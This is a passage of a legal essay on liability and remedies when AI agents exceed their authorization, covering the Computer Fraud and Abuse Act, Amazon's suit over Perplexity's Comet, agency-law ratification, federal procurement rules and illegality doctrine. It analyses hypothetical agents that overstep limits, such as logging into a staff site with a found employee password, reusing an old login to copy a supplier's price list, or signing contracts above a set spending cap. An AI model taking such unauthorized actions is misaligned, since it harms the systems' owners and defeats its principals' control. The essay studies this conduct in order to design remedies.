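
Suppose one of the supplier's regular customers has a valid login and is allowed to use the price list to place orders. The customer's AI agent copies the whole list to train a pricing model, which the supplier's terms forbid. Under *Van Buren* this is probably not hacking, because the customer was entitled to open the file. Yet the customer has gained much the same advantage as the wholesaler whose agent used an old login.

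An exclusion remedy could reasonably go further than the CFAA here. The Court read the statute narrowly because a broad reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity." Losing a copied price list is not a criminal penalty, so there is less reason to ignore limits a website sets by contract.

But website operators write their own terms and have an incentive to write them broadly. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's post on the August ruling, expects server operators to claim more control than they need. If breaking any term counted as exceeding permission, Amazon could argue that Perplexity owed it the earnings from each purchase in which an agent skipped the advertisements. The remedy would then protect Amazon's way of selling from competition.

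*Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit case that Wu discusses, suggests a way to limit such claims. Rimini provided technical support to companies that had licensed Oracle's software. It downloaded support files for these customers using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court found no violation of California's computer-access statute, because the customers were entitled to the files and Rimini had only used a forbidden method of collecting them.

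An exclusion remedy could similarly apply only when the limit the agent exceeded protects the thing taken. The supplier's ban on training protects its price list, so the remedy would cover the customer's copy and the resulting model. Amazon's ban on unidentified agents mostly governs how customers reach pages they are already allowed to see. If the Assistant opened a customer's own order history at that customer's request, Amazon would have a weak claim to make Perplexity destroy it, but the claim would be strong if the Assistant opened another customer's history.

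Amazon might answer that its rule also serves security. McCarthy, who is highly critical of the March order, accepts that platforms have an interest in preventing fraud and in knowing when software is using customer accounts. Those interests can justify blocking an agent or suing for breach of contract, but they do not mean that the principal holds anything it should give back.

Contract claims can be substantial even without a remedy that bars the principal from benefiting. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public LinkedIn profiles did not count as access without authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder?*, 2026).

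### Wu's test, and an agent that goes too far for its user

Wu proposes asking whom an agent is acting for instead of where it runs. A provider whose agent follows a user's directions would be presumed to share the user's permission to enter a website. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own objectives.

The proposal rests partly on agency law, which limits a human agent's authority to what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A provider that uses a shopper's login for its own commercial project is no longer acting on the shopper's behalf, just as an employee who runs a private errand during a delivery is no longer acting for the employer. Wu also argues from *Van Buren* that a user who may enter an account should not lose that right because of the software they choose. The CFAA is also a criminal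 statute, so people need to know in advance whether they are breaking it.

On the facts Chesney found, Perplexity would pass this test. It used account information to carry out the purchases users had requested. Wu does not think disguising the Assistant as Chrome changes this, because the disguise only helped the agent finish the user's task.

The test works less well when an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved. Suppose a shopper asks for the cheapest toaster at a particular store. The agent finds an employee's password on a public web page, logs into the staff site and buys the toaster at the employee discount. The provider earns only its usual fee.

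Wu's exception does not apply, because the provider had no project of its own. The provider inherits the shopper's permission, but the shopper had no permission to enter the staff site, so the entry remains unauthorized. Wu then looks for the intent that the CFAA requires in the user the agent was acting for, and the shopper intended only to buy a toaster. A hacking claim would probably fail against both the provider and the shopper, and the shopper would keep the discount.

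An agent that takes an unauthorized shortcut toward the user's goal is a typical case of overreach. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that AI models can behave in surprising ways and misinterpret instructions, and an agent that does so may not be serving anyone's private agenda. Wu sorts conduct into the user's errand and the provider's project, but such a shortcut does not fit comfortably into either.

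For criminal liability, letting both parties off may be the right result. An exclusion remedy needs a different rule, one that treats the agent's act as overreach even though no person intended it. Wu's question would still help identify who gained. If the provider kept the shopper's session data to train its next model, it would be using the session for its own ends and should lose that data, even if every purchase was proper.

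### The user

To compare the possible principals, suppose the wholesaler in the purchasing example rents its agent from a software company, which runs the agent on an AI developer's model. The wholesaler is the user and the software company is the deployer.

The wholesaler gained the most, because it got the price list, the contract and the better pricing model. It could have reduced the risk by keeping old passwords out of the agent's reach, but it had told the agent not to enter other firms' systems and could not change how the model responded to that instruction. It can fairly say it was not to blame, but that is no reason for it to keep another company's confidential prices.

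Individual consumers can do even less to prevent overreach, and the August ruling may expose them to lawsuits. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking or other claims against its own customers if the user is the one who accesses a website. An exclusion remedy would be milder, because the shopper with the toaster would return it or pay the normal price without being accused of hacking.

### The deployer

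The software company earns a fee, and perhaps a commission on the wholesaler's purchases. It may also hold logs that contain the supplier's prices, which it could use to improve the service it sells to the wholesaler's competitors.

Deployers usually have the most practical control over a particular agent. They decide which websites and passwords it can reach, how much it can spend and what records it keeps. Perplexity chose the user-agent string its browser sent, and individual shoppers probably did not know about it. A deployer will therefore find it harder than a user to claim that there was nothing it could have done. Its claim is stronger if the agent found a way around sensible controls, or if the user supplied a password and said it was valid.

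Outsiders may struggle to establish what a deployer kept. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and alleged that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods," as Constantin reports. A supplier seeking the return of its price list would face the same difficulty and would need access to the deployer's records to resolve it.

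### The developer

The developer may gain nothing from the overreach. If it charges for each use of its model, it earns about the same whether the agent searches public catalogs or breaks into the supplier's system. It gains more if it receives records of the session and trains a later model on them, because that model might be better at finding prices or at getting past login pages.

Developers, unlike the others, can train a model to stop when it meets a restriction, which would help every deployer that uses it. But a developer does not normally know what the wholesaler has forbidden or which systems a supplier has closed. The developer looks innocent if it supplied a model with no known tendency to break rules, but much less so if its own tests had revealed that tendency.

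When one company fills all three roles, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion, a court does not need to divide the benefit among principals, but liability can still be doubtful. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general view that the CFAA probably does not cover that intrusion, partly because no human decided to break in.

### Following the benefit when control is divided

Divided control supports a serious objection to the whole remedy. If several parties jointly shape what an agent does, as Cheong and others stress in *AI Agents are not ready*, a rule that bars "the principal" from benefiting has no clear target.

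The litigation over Comet supports this, because one court treated Perplexity as the party that entered Amazon's computers and another treated the user as that party. Goldman finds the same uncertainty in older cases. In the *Cablevision* case, a company offered a remote video recorder, and the court held that the customers who pressed the record button had made the copies. Yet Ticketmaster won a case against RMG. The facts are murky, but Goldman understands that RMG supplied software that ticket brokers then operated themselves. He expects courts to examine in detail how much a provider of AI agents helps its users, and he expects inconsistent results and high legal costs to follow.

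Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, holds that AI agents are not independent actors. Like the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool, this view prevents a company from blaming its software, but it does not settle which of the people and companies behind the software should be held responsible for a particular act.

An exclusion remedy can avoid much of this difficulty because it depends on who benefited rather than who was at fault. A court may have to choose among the user, the deployer and the developer when deciding who committed a wrong, but it can find that all three hold proceeds. The wholesaler would give up the price list and the advantages gained from it, the software company would delete its copies and surrender any commission on the tainted contract, and the developer would remove the session from its training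 data. Each would lose only its own gain, so the supplier would not collect the same benefit three times.

This approach also closes a loophole. If the bar applied only to the user, the software company could keep the price list and sell insights from it to other wholesalers. Like the private-search rule in *Burdeau*, a bar on a single principal would encourage a market in improperly obtained information.

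The same approach works when the user is the victim. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent overpaid because its deployer had a deal with the seller. The seller did nothing without permission, and the user only lost money. The deployer is the principal that used the agent for its own ends, so it should give up whatever the seller paid it. The person whose permission was exceeded can object, and any principal that gained at that person's expense can lose the benefit.

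The party that benefits from an intrusion may still not be the one best able to prevent it. A developer on a flat fee might lose nothing, even though it could have prevented the intrusion more cheaply than anyone else. The wholesaler would bear most of the loss and would have to press for safer models through its contracts, for example by requiring the software company to cover losses from overreach. A large wholesaler could probably obtain such a term but an individual shopper could not, which is a reason to keep ordinary liability for negligent developers and deployers alongside the exclusion remedy.

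The rule is also harsher on a user who has spent the gain in good faith. If the wholesaler passed its savings on to customers before it learned of the intrusion, an order to repay the savings would leave it worse off than if it had never used the agent. A court could reduce the payment and still forbid the wholesaler to use the price list again. The case for leniency would end if the wholesaler kept using the prices after learning where they came from.

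## Ratification: how a principal can adopt an unauthorized act

Under existing agency law, a principal that keeps a benefit after learning how its agent obtained it may thereby ratify the agent's act. The principal then gets both the deal and its liabilities. An exclusion remedy would apply to many of the same facts, but it would not let the principal choose whether to keep the deal.

### Actual and apparent authority

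A principal needs to ratify only what its agent did without authority. The *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to do so. Section 2.02 extends this to steps the instructions imply, such as the assistant's choice of an overnight service. The wholesaler's agent had a written limit of $50,000, so it had no actual authority to sign for $80,000.

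Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority to bind its principal, even without permission, if the third party reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to be authorized. But if the wholesaler had told the supplier that its agent handled purchasing, and had never mentioned a limit, the supplier could probably enforce the $80,000 contract.

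Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the wholesaler withdraws its agent's permission to buy, a supplier that has dealt with the agent before may keep relying on the agent's authority until doing so is no longer reasonable. Under Section 2.06, if an agent buys without revealing that it works for anyone, its principal cannot rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than a supplier would reasonably have expected.

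### How ratification works

Section 4.01 defines ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, so that it takes effect as if done by an agent with actual authority. Under section 4.03, an act can be ratified only if the person who did it was an agent or claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a firm called AC Referral unlawfully sent an advertisement by text message. The plaintiff claimed that five other companies had ratified the message. The court held that they could not have ratified it because AC Referral was not their agent. Likewise, a company that knowingly buys a stolen price list from another firm would not ratify the theft if the thief never acted for the buyer. The private-search rule in *Burdeau* leaves the same gap in criminal procedure.

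**Assent.** The principal must assent to the act, through words or conduct. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, American, English and French law let a principal ratify without telling the agent or the third party, while German and South African law require the principal to tell one of them. Under the first three, an internal email approving the wholesaler's contract could therefore be enough. Silence does not usually amount to assent, but a court may treat it as assent if the wholesaler had let similar deals stand before and the supplier reasonably took silence for approval.

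A principal that resells goods its agent bought without authority has acted as though it approved the purchase. DeMott explains that ratification does not require a benefit, and that keeping one does not by itself establish ratification, because the principal may have a separate right to it. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado lawyer settled his client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The appeals court declined to find ratification without more facts, because nothing the client signed had told him that accepting the payment would approve what his lawyer did.

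The principal must know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events." Section 4.06 of the Restatement protects principals less, because it releases only those who did not realize they lacked the facts. If a manager at the wholesaler accepts the goods knowing about the overspend but with no reason to suspect an intrusion, the manager has probably ratified only the overspend.

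**Timing.** Under section 4.05, the third party can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies, and DeMott reads the American rule as allowing this even if the third party knew that the agent lacked authority. English law does not allow this withdrawal, because ratification takes effect from the time of the agent's act, before the attempt to withdraw. In Germany, a third party can demand that the principal say whether it will ratify, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. These protections help only a third party that suspects a problem, and the supplier in the example has no reason to suspect one because it doesn't know about the $50,000 limit.

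Section 4.07 does not let a principal ratify only the attractive parts of a transaction. If the agent won a low price by promising monthly orders, the wholesaler cannot take the price and reject the promise. If it ratifies the deal, it also becomes responsible for how the agent got it, such as by making a false statement to the supplier. It is less clear whether that would include the agent's use of the supplier's stolen price list, since the agent never told the supplier anything false about it.

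Once a principal has ratified, section 4.02 makes the act authorized from the date the agent performed it. This normally frees a human agent from liability to the principal. DeMott gives an exception for a principal that was only trying to limit its losses. If an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent, the principal can claim in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent. Under section 4.08, if a principal appears to ratify and later denies it, a third party that reasonably relied on the appearance to its detriment may be able to hold the principal to the ratification.

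### What the choice is worth

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. The principal can wait to see how the market moves before deciding whether it wants the deal. Meanwhile, the third party may believe it has a contract and turn other customers away.

Suppose that an agent's unauthorized deals are equally likely to gain or lose $20,000. A principal that must honor all of them expects to gain nothing on average:

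½ × $20,000 − ½ × $20,000 = $0

A principal that can adopt the winning deals and reject the losing ones expects $10,000 from each:

½ × $20,000 + ½ × $0 = $10,000

Over 100 such deals, the difference is $1 million. The principal gets this option by setting a limit that its agent does not reliably follow. If the wholesaler had authorized purchases of up to $100,000, it would have had to honor a bad $80,000 contract. With a limit of $50,000, it can review the contract before deciding whether to honor it. Low limits help a careful company control its risk, but a cynical company could set them for show and leave the agent free to exceed them.

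Apparent authority reduces the value of the option because it applies to the deals the principal most wants to reject. A contract that costs the wholesaler $20,000 probably favors the supplier, which will want to enforce it. If suppliers can enforce a fraction *p* of the losing deals, the wholesaler's average gain falls to $10,000 × (1 − *p*), which is still $4,000 per deal when *p* is 60%.

Apparent authority does not help a supplier that knew about the limit or had obvious reasons to doubt the agent's authority. A company could therefore keep its option by announcing that any purchase above $50,000 needs a manager's approval. This is fairer than a secret limit, because the supplier can ask for approval before turning other buyers away. The doctrine also does not cover the copying of data. When the wholesaler's agent copied the price list, the supplier was not relying on any belief about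 what the wholesaler had authorized, so the wholesaler alone would decide whether to keep the list or disown the copying.

Principals can exploit the option to ratify without going to court. They can perform the good contracts without comment and refuse the bad ones, and only a supplier with enough money at stake will sue over a refusal. American court records show little sign of this practice, but for that reason they are limited evidence that it doesn't happen. DeMott finds that the party raising ratification is almost always a third party, usually trying to make a principal pay, and that principals rarely use it to enforce a deal.

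### Paying for a benefit and losing it

Because ratification is all or nothing, it already requires a principal that keeps a benefit to accept the obligations that come with it. The wholesaler must pay for the goods, keep its agent's promises and answer for the agent's misstatements. In the United States the doctrine also covers wrongs unrelated to a contract. People injured by an employee often argue that the employer ratified the wrong, and according to DeMott this can expose the employer to punitive damages. If the wholesaler learns of the intrusion and continues to use the price list, the supplier could argue that the wholesaler ratified the intrusion.

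That price may be too low. If the wholesaler owes only the supplier's provable loss of $3,000, it can ratify the deal and still gain $17,000. The table shows the average result for deals an agent obtained by wronging the supplier, assuming that half gain $20,000 and half lose $20,000.

| Rule | Winning deal | Losing deal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal must honor every deal | +$20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
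| The principal chooses and pays nothing extra | +$20,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| The principal chooses and pays $3,000 for each deal it ratifies | +$17,000 | $0 | +$8,500 |
| Exclusion takes the gains, and the principal can reject losing deals | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exclusion takes the gains, and suppliers can enforce losing deals | $0 | −$20,000 | −$10,000 |

Exclusion alone removes the reward for overreach but leaves the principal no worse off than if the agent had stayed within its authorization. Combined with apparent authority, exclusion makes overreach costly, so the principal would have reason to spend up to $10,000 to prevent each such deal.

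That would be too harsh for an agent that exceeded only its principal's own limit. In the courier example, the principal may decide that prompt delivery was worth the extra $50. Nobody else has a complaint, and ratification works well.

Which remedy applies can therefore depend on whose limit the agent broke. A principal may waive only the limits it set itself. The wholesaler can forgive the $30,000 overspend but not the use of the old login, which only the supplier can forgive. Venable similarly warns that ratification does not give a principal more access to a computer system than the system's owner allowed, and that an AI agent may do things its principal "cannot lawfully authorize or ratify."

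### A restricted version in federal procurement

The US government has an unusually strong option to ratify, because apparent authority does not bind it. A company that delivers laptops to a federal office may discover that the official who ordered them had no power to buy anything. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026), usually cited as FAR 1.602-3, sets out when the government may adopt such an agreement.

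The decision to ratify belongs to the head of the contracting activity, and agencies cannot delegate it below the chief of the contracting office. The government must have accepted the goods or services, or must otherwise benefit from the contractor's performance. The contract must be one that an authorized officer could properly have made. A contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable and recommend payment, usually with a lawyer's agreement. Money for the purchase must have been available when the official made the unauthorized commitment. LexBlog adds that the person who ratifies must know all the pertinent facts.

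Under the benefit condition, what the government received is a reason to approve the agreement and pay the contractor. An exclusion remedy would instead take away the wholesaler's benefit. Both prevent a principal from keeping a benefit for free, but the procurement rule depends on a willing seller, and the owner of a copied price list did not agree to sell it.

A company or legislature could adapt the rule to AI agents by requiring approval from someone senior who does not run the agent, and by allowing approval only for deals that an authorized buyer could properly have made. The manager could then approve an $80,000 contract that the agent had negotiated honestly, but not one it had negotiated using prices stolen from the supplier, since no authorized buyer could properly have obtained a contract that way.

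FAR 1.602-3 also discourages agencies from tolerating overreach. They must try to make ratification unnecessary, and they may not use the procedure "in a manner that encourages such commitments." A wholesaler that repeatedly approved its agent's profitable overspending without tightening the controls would violate a rule like this.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite still under way, renumbers the rule as 1.405 and keeps most of the conditions, but drops the ban on encouraging unauthorized commitments. Agencies need only "take actions to avoid the need for ratifications." Defense contracting officers have used the new text since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*, and the FAR Council (2026) included Part 1 in the formal rules it proposed in June. The dropped ban on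 encouragement is the part of the rule most worth copying for AI agents, because the remaining conditions apply to one commitment at a time, so a review under them could miss a pattern of convenient mistakes.

### When the agent is software

Ratification assumes that someone other than the principal acted. The Restatement treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, and its definition of agency requires one person to consent to act for another. Riedl and Desai point out that software does not agree to anyone's control in this way. On a strict reading of these rules, the wholesaler has no agent whose act it could ratify, because it would have signed the contract itself, using a complicated tool.

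Statutes on electronic commerce reach a similar result for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 14, enacted in Massachusetts as *Automated transactions; contracts* (Massachusetts General Court), allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and generally held the person using a tool responsible for its results. They also foresaw in 1999 that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

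The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has similar provisions. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or respond to electronic records. A contract is not invalid merely because such an agent helped to form it, but as the AI company TinyFish notes, Congress required that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person" who would be bound. This condition does not specify when an act the person expressly forbade counts as theirs.

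If courts attribute every contract to the company that runs the software, the option disappears. The wholesaler must honor the losing deals along with the winning ones, and its average gain falls from $10,000 to zero. Suppliers do better than under agency law because they don't have to prove what they reasonably believed about the agent's authority. But a company might still argue that a malfunction caused a losing contract and ask a court to release it on the ground of mistake. If that argument often succeeded, companies could again keep the profitable contracts and escape the rest.

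Attribution also leaves out much of what an AI agent can gain. UETA applies to transactions between people or companies, so it doesn't cover copying a price list without the owner's knowledge. The statute can make the wholesaler a party to the $80,000 contract, but it doesn't determine whether the wholesaler may keep the list.

No American court appears to have decided whether a company can ratify an AI agent's act. The law firm Venable wrote in April 2026 that courts had not squarely addressed how agency doctrines apply to AI agents, and in June another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, still described responsibility for the agents' acts as unsettled. In August, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool, but it was interpreting a hacking statute and did not consider ratification.

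*Mobley v. Workday*, a California case that Frankfurt Kurnit discusses, suggests one way around the problem. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. The court allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. A company, unlike a program, can be an agent in law. A court that followed this reasoning might treat the software company that runs the wholesaler's AI agent as the wholesaler's agent, and the wholesaler could then ratify what the AI agent did.

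Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The wholesaler could not use that defense against a claim for damages. But the statute concerns liability for harm, and a wholesaler that had paid damages could still hold the proceeds.

Running many agents creates a further difficulty, because a company cannot knowingly accept an act that nobody there has noticed. Suppose a retailer's agents make 200,000 purchases a day and exceed a limit in 1% of them. Even if those 2,000 purchases had already been identified, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 167 hours every day, so the retailer will reasonably check only some of them.

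The retailer could also check purchases selectively. If its software flagged only the unauthorized purchases that lost money, staff would reject those and never learn about the profitable ones. The retailer would keep the gains and avoid the losses without ever making the informed decision that ratification requires. Section 4.06 gives a court some room to respond, because a retailer that designed its checks this way knows which purchases it is not reviewing. But a jury following the Ninth Circuit's instruction about "full and complete knowledge" might still find that the retailer had not ratified any of the purchases.

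AI agents keep better records than most human agents do. Venable notes that prompts, logs and outputs can let a court reconstruct what an agent did, although it is uncertain whether a company knows the contents of a log that none of its employees has read. Even good logs may not settle who approved what. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, which introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, anticipates disputes in which no one can clearly explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. An exclusion remedy would avoid the question of what the retailer knew, because the retailer would have to give up the proceeds once the overreach came to light, whether or not anyone there had read the log.

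## Deals an agent strikes without authority

Ratification lets the wholesaler decide whether to keep its agent's $80,000 contract. A court or legislature that took that choice away would have to decide what happens to the contract, which is awkward because the supplier is the victim of the intrusion but may also want the sale. Ratification works well enough when the agent only overspent, but the case is harder when the agent also used the supplier's confidential prices to get a better deal.

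### Four treatments of the $80,000 contract

The law could treat the contract as void for both sides, let only the supplier cancel it, enforce it but take the wholesaler's profit, or let only the supplier enforce it. The table shows who ends up with what, depending on when the supplier learns of the intrusion and what the goods are then worth.

| Treatment | Before delivery, goods worth $100,000 | Before delivery, goods now worth $70,000 | After delivery and payment, goods worth $100,000 |
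|---|---|---|---|
| Void for both | Supplier keeps the goods, wholesaler gains nothing | Wholesaler escapes a $10,000 loss at the supplier's expense | Wholesaler returns the goods for a refund or pays $20,000 more, but only if a court will unwind the sale |
| Voidable by the supplier | Supplier cancels, wholesaler gains nothing | Supplier enforces, wholesaler loses $10,000 | Supplier cancels, with the same result as an unwound sale |
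| Binding, profit taken | Wholesaler gets the goods and gives up $20,000 | Wholesaler loses $10,000 | Wholesaler gives up $20,000 |
| Binding on the wholesaler only | Supplier refuses to deliver, wholesaler gains nothing | Supplier enforces, wholesaler loses $10,000 | Wholesaler keeps $20,000 |

Voiding the contract for both sides protects the supplier only if prices don't fall. If they do, the wholesaler can escape the contract by revealing its own agent's intrusion, so the intrusion insures it against a bad deal. *The Illegality Defence after Patel v Mirza* (Burrows, 2022) describes an English case with a similar result, *Re Mahmoud and Ispahani*. Wartime rules prohibited trading linseed oil without a license, and a licensed seller agreed to supply a buyer who falsely claimed to have one. The buyer then refused the oil, and the seller's claim failed because neither side could enforce the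 contract.

Letting only the supplier cancel avoids this problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for contracts induced by lawless agents. But this gives the supplier an option much like the one the wholesaler has under ratification. A supplier with a year to decide could watch the market first. A short deadline, running from the day the supplier learns of the intrusion, would limit this.

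Taking the profit disturbs trade least, since the goods stay where they are. A court must then measure the profit and decide who receives it. The supplier ends up with the full value of its goods if it receives the $20,000, but only the $80,000 sale price if the money goes to the state.

Making the contract bind only the wholesaler is closest to the exclusionary rule, because both deny a wrongdoer the help of a court. This approach is useless once both sides have performed, because the wholesaler already has the goods and doesn't need a court. A cynical principal could therefore defeat it by insisting on immediate delivery.

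### California's unlicensed contractors

California has dealt with this weakness in its law on contractors. Section 7031 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 7031* (2026), prevents contractors from suing for payment unless they held the required license throughout the job, "regardless of the merits" of the claim. The California Legislature's *AB 678* (2001) also let customers recover what they had already paid an unlicensed contractor. Murai (2022), in *Does Section 7031 bar a licensed contractor from seeking compensation for work*, calls the bar on suing a "shield" and the customer's right to recover payments a "sword."

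Customers can recover far more than an unlicensed contractor's profit. FindLaw's *White v. Cridlebaugh, No. F053843* (2009) summarizes a case in which the owners of a retirement home recovered everything they had paid an unlicensed company, with no deduction for its materials and services. The guidance to a model jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 4561. Damages* (2016), confirms that customers recover all compensation "regardless of any seeming injustice to the contractor."

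Customers are therefore very well protected, including some who knew the contractor had no license. An early draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 678* (2001), would have denied repayment to customers who knew this beforehand, but that exception did not survive. The law firm Tyson & Mendes cites a 2010 decision, *Alatriste v. Cesar's Exterior Designs*, under which an owner who knew can still recover the full amount.

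Courts have called section 7031 harsh, draconian and unjust, as Murai notes, but they still uphold it. According to the Supreme Court of California, earlier decisions softened the rule for contractors who had substantially complied with the licensing law, but the statute now limits that defense.

Under a rule this severe, the wholesaler would return the goods and the supplier would keep the $80,000, so the wholesaler would lose four times what it had gained. That might be a powerful deterrent, but a contractor can avoid the penalty by checking its own license, whereas the wholesaler would face it despite having forbidden the intrusion. A remedy that applies without proof of blame is much easier to defend if it takes only the gain. The rule would also tempt a supplier that noticed the intrusion to say nothing until the wholesaler had paid. An exception for customers who knew, like the one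 California dropped, would remove that temptation.

Other courts have been more willing to enforce unlicensed businesses' contracts. Solicitors Journal's *Hawkins v Abarbanel* reports a 2025 decision by the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from the Cayman Islands. A company without the required business licenses had lent $407,000, and the borrower tried to void the loan. The Privy Council enforced it because one licensing statute was meant to protect local businesses from foreign competitors and the other to raise revenue, and neither purpose required voiding loans. Voiding all of an unlicensed business's contracts would also have disrupted its employment and utility agreements.

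The reasoning in *Hawkins* supports limiting the exclusion remedy. The supplier's login is there to protect its prices, so cancelling a contract that the agent won by using those prices serves that purpose, but cancelling the wholesaler's unrelated orders would not.

### A negotiator with two loyalties

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961) involved a human agent with a conflict of interest. Adolphe Wenzell was a vice president of the investment bank First Boston and an unpaid consultant to the federal Bureau of the Budget. He took part in early negotiations on the government's behalf for a $100 million power plant near Memphis, and his bank had a good chance of arranging the financing. The government later cancelled the contract because it no longer needed the power. The company hired to build the plant sued for its costs, and a lower court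 awarded it about $1.87 million.

The Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three. A criminal statute barred people from acting for the government in business with firms in whose profits they had an interest. The statute did not address the validity of contracts, but the Court held that the government could refuse to honor this one. Otherwise the public would be bound by the kind of bargain the statute was meant to prevent. Because corruption is hard to detect, the rule applied even if the other party "ostensibly appears entirely innocent." The Court did not consider this harsh, since the company's backers had recognized Wenzell's conflict almost from the beginning.

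In *Mississippi Valley*, the conflicted agent's principal could escape the deal, and the other party bore the loss. That rule is sensible when the principal is the victim, like the user in Riedl and Desai's example, who could cancel the purchase after the agent overpaid. In the wholesaler's case, the same rule would reward the company whose agent broke into the supplier's system.

The Court cited an older case, *Crocker v. United States* (1916), that is closer to the wholesaler's position. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a company failed to collect payment for 4,912 satchels it had supplied to the government. The Supreme Court traced the wrongdoing to the company's decision to employ a man named Lorenz.

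In his *Mississippi Valley* dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan was uncomfortable with the government's windfall. Officials had known about Wenzell's position and encouraged him to continue, and the government raised the illegality only after the project became politically controversial. Harlan agreed that none of this would matter if Wenzell had a prohibited interest, but he did not think the mere probability of future business amounted to one.

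The majority left open the possibility of limiting windfalls in other cases. If the government had received and kept something tangible, the company might have recovered the value of what it supplied. California does not give unlicensed builders this credit, but an exclusion remedy should allow it. A supplier that cancels after delivery and takes back its goods should return the $80,000.

### Proportionality in *Patel v. Mirza*

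The UK Supreme Court's *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016) replaced a rigid rule about illegal agreements with a more flexible test. Patel gave Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never came, so Mirza did not place the bets, but he kept the money. The older rule, which barred claimants who had to rely on their own illegal conduct, would have let Mirza keep it. RPC's *Illegality* notes that judges and the Law Commission, England's law reform body, had long criticized the law for such results.

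All nine justices ordered Mirza to repay the money. The majority told courts to consider the purpose of the law someone broke, any other relevant public policies, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. Proportionality may depend on how serious and intentional the conduct was, how central it was to the contract, and whether one party was much more to blame than the other.

Neither man was innocent, but the decision is useful here because it separates refunds from profits. Patel got back his stake but no winnings. Burrows points to the same distinction in *Grondona v Stoffel & Co*, where a woman who had taken part in a mortgage fraud recovered damages from her negligent solicitors, partly because she wanted compensation for a loss rather than a profit from the fraud.

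Suppose the wholesaler pays in advance and the supplier discovers the intrusion before delivery. Following *Patel*, a court could refuse to order delivery but make the supplier refund the $80,000. Both sides would be back where they started, which is the purpose of an exclusion remedy.

The test's outcome is less predictable if the wholesaler sues for the goods. The intrusion was serious and probably central to the low price, but the wholesaler did not intend it. A sympathetic judge might let the bargain stand, much as a court following *Herring* might let the wholesaler keep the price list. But a claimant who is not to blame can still lose. 12 King's Bench Walk's *Thou shalt not kill. And if you do…. thou shalt not receive* (2026) describes a UK Supreme Court decision that applied *Patel* to a man who had killed people but was not guilty by reason of insanity. He could not recover damages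 for the consequences of the killings.

Critics object to this unpredictability. In his separate judgment in *Patel*, Lord Sumption warned against substituting "a new mess for the old one," a phrase St John's Chambers borrowed for the title of *Illegality a new mess for the old one* (2018). McCamus (2026), in *Is Illegality a Defence to Restitutionary Claims?*, considers the English approach deeply flawed and prefers the modern American, Australian and Canadian law. An exclusion remedy could avoid much of the uncertainty by always stripping the principal of the gains and applying proportionality only to anything beyond them.

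### Rules written for automated contracts

Laws on automated contracting mostly address mistakes rather than misconduct. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the resulting transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

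Under Section 10, if a collector selling a watch to a dealer's AI agent types $80 instead of $800, and the agent accepts without asking for confirmation, the collector can cancel the sale and the dealer loses the bargain. The section can deprive a principal of a profit, but only when a human on the other side made the error. The general law of mistake and the parties' contract govern most other errors, and Section 10 does not address an agent that gets a good price by breaking into a computer system.

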